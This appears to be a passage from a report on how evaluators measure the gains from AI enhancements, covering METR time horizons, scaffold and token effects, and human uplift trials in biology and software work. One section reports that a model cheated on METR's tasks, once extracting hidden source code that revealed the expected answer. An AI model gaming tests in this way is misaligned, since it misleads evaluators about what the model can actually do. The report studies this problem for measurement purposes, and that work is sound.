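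The more awkward problem is that a month of progress includes whatever developers did in that month, from larger training runs to better algorithms, post-training and scaffolds, so its content varies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from time horizons. A gain worth six months at the old rate would be worth about three at the new one. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so months can't serve as an indirect measure of compute. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration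 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The ratio between two models' horizons also depends on the task suite. On METR's original suite, the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 was 8.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 138 minutes, a ratio of 16. On the larger suite, they were 3.6 and 214 minutes, a ratio of 59. To make the larger suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The same improvement is therefore four doublings on the original suite and nearly six on the larger one.

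### What scaffolds and tokens do to a measured horizon

Evidence on actual enhancements is limited, and much of it shows little effect. METR (2026) tested whether model developers' coding scaffolds gave longer horizons than its own general ones. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has the model propose several actions at each step and rate them before carrying one out.

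Neither difference was statistically significant. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR then raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to respond. METR also thought that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might do better there, but doubted that the gain would exceed a factor of two, which would still represent three to seven months of progress.

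METR produced a second comparison when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. These are the horizons on the original tasks:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.05 |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 1.34 |
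| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.93 |

Nobody intended the move to improve or weaken any model, yet the ratios range from 0.65 to 1.34. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 showed real differences, which METR attributes to their sensitivity to the scaffold and its prompts. The rise of a third for Sonnet 4.5 could be chance. A ratio of 1.3 from one run of the suite would therefore be weak evidence that a new prompt improves a model's performance.

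Scaffolds make a large difference on some other tests. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds across five models on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants and found that the choice of scaffold changed a single model's accuracy by up to 28 points. METR's null results are good evidence about two models on software tasks, but they don't show that the choice of scaffold is unimportant for other kinds of work.

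The largest measured effect came from AISI's cyber tests, where extra tokens raised the 80% horizon sevenfold. That is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to about 13 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 22 months at its older estimate of 8 months. METR's extra tokens may have had so little effect because its starting budget of 8 million tokens was already larger than AISI's, but the models and tasks also differed.

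AISI nonetheless caps its official series at 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what the models can do. The series stays comparable over time only because AISI leaves out some enhancements that a safety evaluator would want to measure.

### When 50% and 80% disagree

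On the older suite, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. On LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by 8%. At the 207-day doubling time, the first increase represents about seven months of progress and the second about three weeks.

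Part of the disagreement comes from the fitted curve. METR (2026) later corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow and tended to lower the 80% horizons. A more basic problem is that each curve uses only two numbers, h and β, to describe success on tasks from one second to 30 hours, so results at one end of the range distort the estimate at the other.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. It edited the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and changed nothing else. The edited results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. A real enhancement that only removed careless errors on short tasks would therefore get a ratio of 0.75 at the usual 50% success rate and look like a loss of capability.

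An evaluator can fix this fairly easily by using a curve with the same slope for all models. An extra success can then only lengthen the horizon, and the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at 50%, 80% or any other success level. METR also tried a curve of this kind, and it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the other methods did. However, with a fixed slope, the evaluator can't distinguish an enhancement that improves reliability on short tasks from one that extends a model's reach on long tasks.

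Neither horizon covers tasks where a failure has very serious consequences. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length range, with errors in well under 1% of them. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks.

### Cheating, and the shortage of long tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

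| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top and bottom rows are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over 13 months of progress at the fastest rate in the earlier table and over 31 months at the slowest. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. An enhancement such as a new scaffold could double the measured horizon by discouraging cheating, without making the model any better at the tasks.

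Long tasks are also scarce. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so an enhancement that doubled a 12-hour horizon could not be measured reliably. A single group of tasks can also greatly change the estimate for a model with a long horizon. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few research engineering tasks at which the model excelled.

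METR extended its tests in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The longer tasks extend the range the tests can measure, though their lengths are estimates. The results on open-ended tasks suggest that length isn't the only thing that makes a task difficult, since models did worse where success depends on judgement than where a program can check the answer.

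### Horizons in other domains

A model's horizon depends on the type of task. METR found that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. An enhancement can also lengthen some horizons more than others. For example, better image perception might multiply the horizon for screen work without changing the one for code.

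AISI's cyber series comes closest to measuring a time horizon for a dangerous capability. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, and expert completion times are available for over a third of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes under the token cap. The horizon's doubling time is 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. The evidence is weaker for the longest tasks, because only six take eight hours or more and few of those have human timings.

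The cyber and software trends are similar, at 4.7 and 4.2 months, which gives some support to using months as a common unit across the two fields. It is less clear whether either trend holds outside benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that real research inside those companies is messier than benchmark tasks and that models' horizons on it are much shorter. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Kwa and colleagues had found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. Their messy tasks came from automatically scored benchmarks, so Naam's evidence is more relevant to work outside benchmarks. However, the slower growth he reports covers only a few months at one company, which is a short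 record from which to infer a trend.

### Short tasks can be dangerous

Task length is a reasonable guide to danger when the harm requires sustained work without supervision, as in AI research or the 32-step network attack described earlier, but a poor one when the obstacle is rare knowledge. METR's method makes this problem worse because it bases a task's length only on successful attempts. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks, though METR says they often failed for irrelevant reasons. If nine out of ten specialists could not solve a problem in pathogen design and the tenth solved it in ten minutes, the method would record the problem as a ten-minute task.

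A task-length horizon would capture little of a model's gains in biology. On AISI's short questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and frontier models have far surpassed them in biology. AISI adds that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in the laboratory as a trained researcher. An enhancement that helped a novice notice a contaminated culture could matter a great deal, but it would hardly register in expert hours because an expert sees the problem at a glance. Waiting time can instead inflate the measure, since an experiment may last two weeks because cells grow slowly, without requiring two weeks of skilled work.

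Harm can also come from many short tasks done at once. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. That rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but an attacker could run the same one-hour search for flaws on thousands of programs. A scaffold that made these searches cheap to run would add to the danger without lengthening the model's time horizon.

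Even for AI research, where task length ought to be most informative, METR has had to rely on other evidence. It based its judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate such research partly on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Doubling a model's horizon also does not double the amount of work that people can hand over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complex and take longer to fix. METR says that converting a horizon into a research speed-up would require recording how long people spend prompting a model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

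## Can experts or trials with human participants measure the uplift directly?

A time horizon describes the work a model does alone, but many danger thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help. Human uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it most directly by giving a model to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results.

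### Thresholds defined by help to people

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The assistance is judged against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the wording doesn't specify whether the model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

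Other companies set thresholds for different actors. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons. Google DeepMind's thresholds concern actors with low to medium resources. One covers "significant" harm and another "severe" harm, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for not explaining the difference.

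To apply any of these thresholds, an evaluator has to know who receives the help, what it lets them do, and what they could have done anyway. A test score or a multiple of training compute doesn't include that information. A trial can include all of it, so human uplift is the quantity most directly relevant to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The same companies' earlier policies used compute intervals to determine when to test a model, not how much help to a would-be attacker was too much.

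Human uplift doesn't cover every threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes cyber risk partly as lower barriers for malicious actors, which a trial could measure. But it also includes automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, which may involve no human participant.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

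Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five without models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

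The low success rates caused this uncertainty. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

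Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but its result makes a very large average effect unlikely.

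The benefit of using models was clearer in partial progress. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a higher share of the group with models completed the step. These gains could matter to someone who has more than eight weeks.

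Many participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. Two fifths of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. The groups with and without models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

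The trial also covered only part of the problem, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, or as an estimate of what people could do with extra scaffolding and tools.

### Trials with written questions and plans

Gains have been much larger on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, using models from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, worked on longer tasks, with each person assigned to just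 one of these conditions.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in experiments, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while expert virologists without models scored 22%.

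The two trials had different tasks and participants, so their ratios are only loosely comparable. Still, an evaluator who had seen the 3.5-fold gain on written tasks would probably have expected a larger gain in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

The result also depends on what the people without a model receive. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and those without models scored 58%, while those with models scored 53%. The models may have added little because participants already had the most useful source.

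AI developers run similar trials before releasing models, usually on planning tasks. Early trials found little uplift. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND trial with 45 participants. Teams with a model and the internet wrote attack plans that did not score significantly higher than plans from teams with the internet alone. OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students in January 2024 and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

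Later trials found more uplift. Anthropic's 2025 trials on acquiring biological weapons showed notable uplift from Claude 4, and Zhang and colleagues say this contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virology planning task as those with only the internet. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card in 2026, Anthropic tested 33 such biologists, and those with models scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without.

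| Trial | Participants | Task | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Cell culture only | 55% | 69% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 novices | Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written plans and protocols | 0.37 | 0.64 |

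The scores for Mythos Preview give a ratio of 1.73, lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but the newer model didn't necessarily help less. When people without a model already score 0.37, even a perfect score with a model gives a ratio of only 2.7. The tasks and participants may also have differed.

A plan that scores higher may still not be workable. Anthropic's graders judged that neither group in the Mythos Preview trial produced a fully viable plan. The number of viable plans is closer to what the threshold describes than the average score is, but the average can still give early warning, as the number of steps completed does in a simulated network attack.

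### Developers who expected to be faster

For AI research, the relevant people are the companies' own staff. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind says it may judge how close its models are to its AI research thresholds partly from how much they accelerate its work. METR's trial with software developers gives reason for caution about relying on staff impressions of that acceleration.

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

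That trial used tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. An increasing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some worked on something else while running several AI agents at once, which made their time on any one task hard to measure. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

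This problem could affect uplift trials in other fields too. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, fewer people will agree to do without it, and those who do agree will be less typical. Comparing against the tools of 2021, as OpenAI's threshold requires, will also become harder.

A survey would not need people willing to work without AI, but it would again rely on self-assessment. In its May 2026 survey on how AI changes the value of people's work, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest change of any group. METR suspects the staff had in mind its earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual gains. It also thinks the highest estimates in the survey are probably too high.

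### How expert judgement works

Experts can assess dangers that researchers can't reproduce in a trial. In the simplest method, a specialist reads a model's answers or plans and rates how useful they would be to an attacker. This is quick, but the rating depends on one person's standards and beliefs about what an attacker would find difficult.

In a structured survey, many people give estimates separately, see the others' estimates and often their reasons, and can then revise their own. Collecting the first estimates separately keeps a confident speaker from influencing them. Estimates often move closer together in the second round, but agreement doesn't make them accurate.

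Experts can also estimate the probability of each step in a risk model. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance that someone attempts a certain attack in a given year. Assuming the earlier steps succeed, they put the chance of getting the materials at 20%, of producing the weapon at 5%, and of using it successfully at 10%. Multiplying the four gives a 0.01% annual chance of a successful attack. A new model that raised the chance of producing the weapon from 5% to 15% would triple the overall risk.

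If each of the four original estimates is double the true value, the total is 16 times too high, but the tripling is still correct as long as the production step was overestimated by the same factor with and without the model. Experts' estimates of uplift can therefore be more reliable than their estimates of absolute risk. Some researchers are also trying to replace the experts with language models, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 SaferAI report on this.

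In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By May 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, matching teams of top virologists. So at least that part of the condition seems to have been met, but no one can directly check whether the risk has risen as the experts expected.

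Companies rely on expert judgement when tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI used expert assessments as well as test results when it warned in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but said that reaching that conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like.

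### How accurate the experts were

The laboratory trial gave FRI an unusual chance to check forecasts about uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the share of novices in each group who would complete all three core tasks. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median forecasts, with the ratio between them added:

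| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Most respondents overestimated the success rate in both groups. Chance could explain the error for the internet group, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, but it can't easily explain the error for the group with models. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%.

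The virologists made the largest errors, but the ratio between their two medians is 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis gave for the core tasks. They may have misjudged how hard the tasks were for novices more than how much the models would help. If so, their errors would be weak evidence that knowledge of laboratory work is little help in judging uplift. This explanation is tentative because there were only 17 virologists and the result is so uncertain.

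Expert forecasters also overestimated how much AI would speed up METR's developers. In a comment reproduced by Willison, one of the researchers says the forecasters were far too optimistic even after learning how much experience the developers had with AI. Forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low, and Parry and colleagues note that models have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Experts may therefore underestimate how quickly models improve on tests and overestimate how much the improvement helps people.

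Forecasts of the danger itself varied far more. When Parry and colleagues asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's result. Asked to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that models raised success from 5% to 25%, respondents gave a median forecast of 0.7%. They evidently thought much of the risk depends on things other than laboratory skill.

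### The people a trial doesn't represent

A trial measures the average effect on its participants, but a threshold may depend on a few exceptional people. If OpenAI's wording means that a model must enable 0.01% of novices, a trial would have to give the model to 10,000 novices to expect one success. If none of 77 people succeeded, the true success rate could still be nearly 4%.

Average participants may also use a model less effectively than a determined attacker would. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models scored 25% on a molecular biology test, while the models alone scored 49%. The novices would often have scored higher by accepting the models' answers. On some other tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, people with models beat the models alone, so neither kind of score is a reliable upper limit for the other.

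Developers also release new models faster than trials can be completed. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 only in August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and the results appeared in February 2026. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models. Hong and colleagues add that people are becoming more used to working with models, so the same model might help a new group of novices more than it helped theirs.

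A trial of human uplift doesn't measure what a model can do when nobody is directing each step. An AI agent that breaks into a network by itself may pose the same danger whether its owner is a novice or an expert. To assess that risk, evaluators need to test the model on its own and judge how much access and supervision it would have.

### Comparing the same model with and without an enhancement

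Most uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they don't show what an enhancement contributes. In the laboratory trial, participants could choose among several companies' models, none of which had a special scaffold. To isolate an enhancement's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to three groups: one with only the internet, one with a model, and one with the same model and the enhancement. The difference in performance between the last two groups would be the enhancement's uplift.

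Developers don't always make changes one at a time. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and reduced the cost of making a common test protein by 40%. The largest improvement came when the team gave the model internet access, a computer and data analysis tools. The team improved the DNA template and other materials at the same time, so it's unclear from the result how much the tools helped.

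*AI-augmented predictions* comes closer to the right design. The researchers gave each forecaster one of three assistants. Two were built on a frontier model, one designed to give good forecasting advice and the other a "noisy" version. The third was a weaker model that gave no such advice. In an exploratory analysis that left out one unusual question, the well-designed assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. The 12-point difference is an estimate of what better instructions added for human users, though the researchers warn that outliers make the pattern uncertain.

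The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with a model, and a new scaffold raises this to 13%. A trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With an easier task, about 185 people in each group would give the same chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 69%, but success at an easier task is weaker evidence about a danger threshold. For short written tasks, each person can work both with and without the scaffold, which reduces the number further. This design suits laboratory work less well, because people keep the skills they learned in the first half of the trial.

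One advantage of testing an enhancement rather than a model is that participants need not know which version they have. For example, everyone could use the same chatbot, with only some versions able to search an extra database. When a trial tests a model, people know whether they have a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues note that participants' expectations may influence the result because no placebo exists.

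Such a trial could also detect benefits that a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would not measure. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices might benefit from interfaces, such as augmented reality, that demonstrate a technique instead of describing it. Such an interface would not change the model's answers on a written test, so its CEG on that test would be 1, even if it helped many more people succeed in the laboratory.
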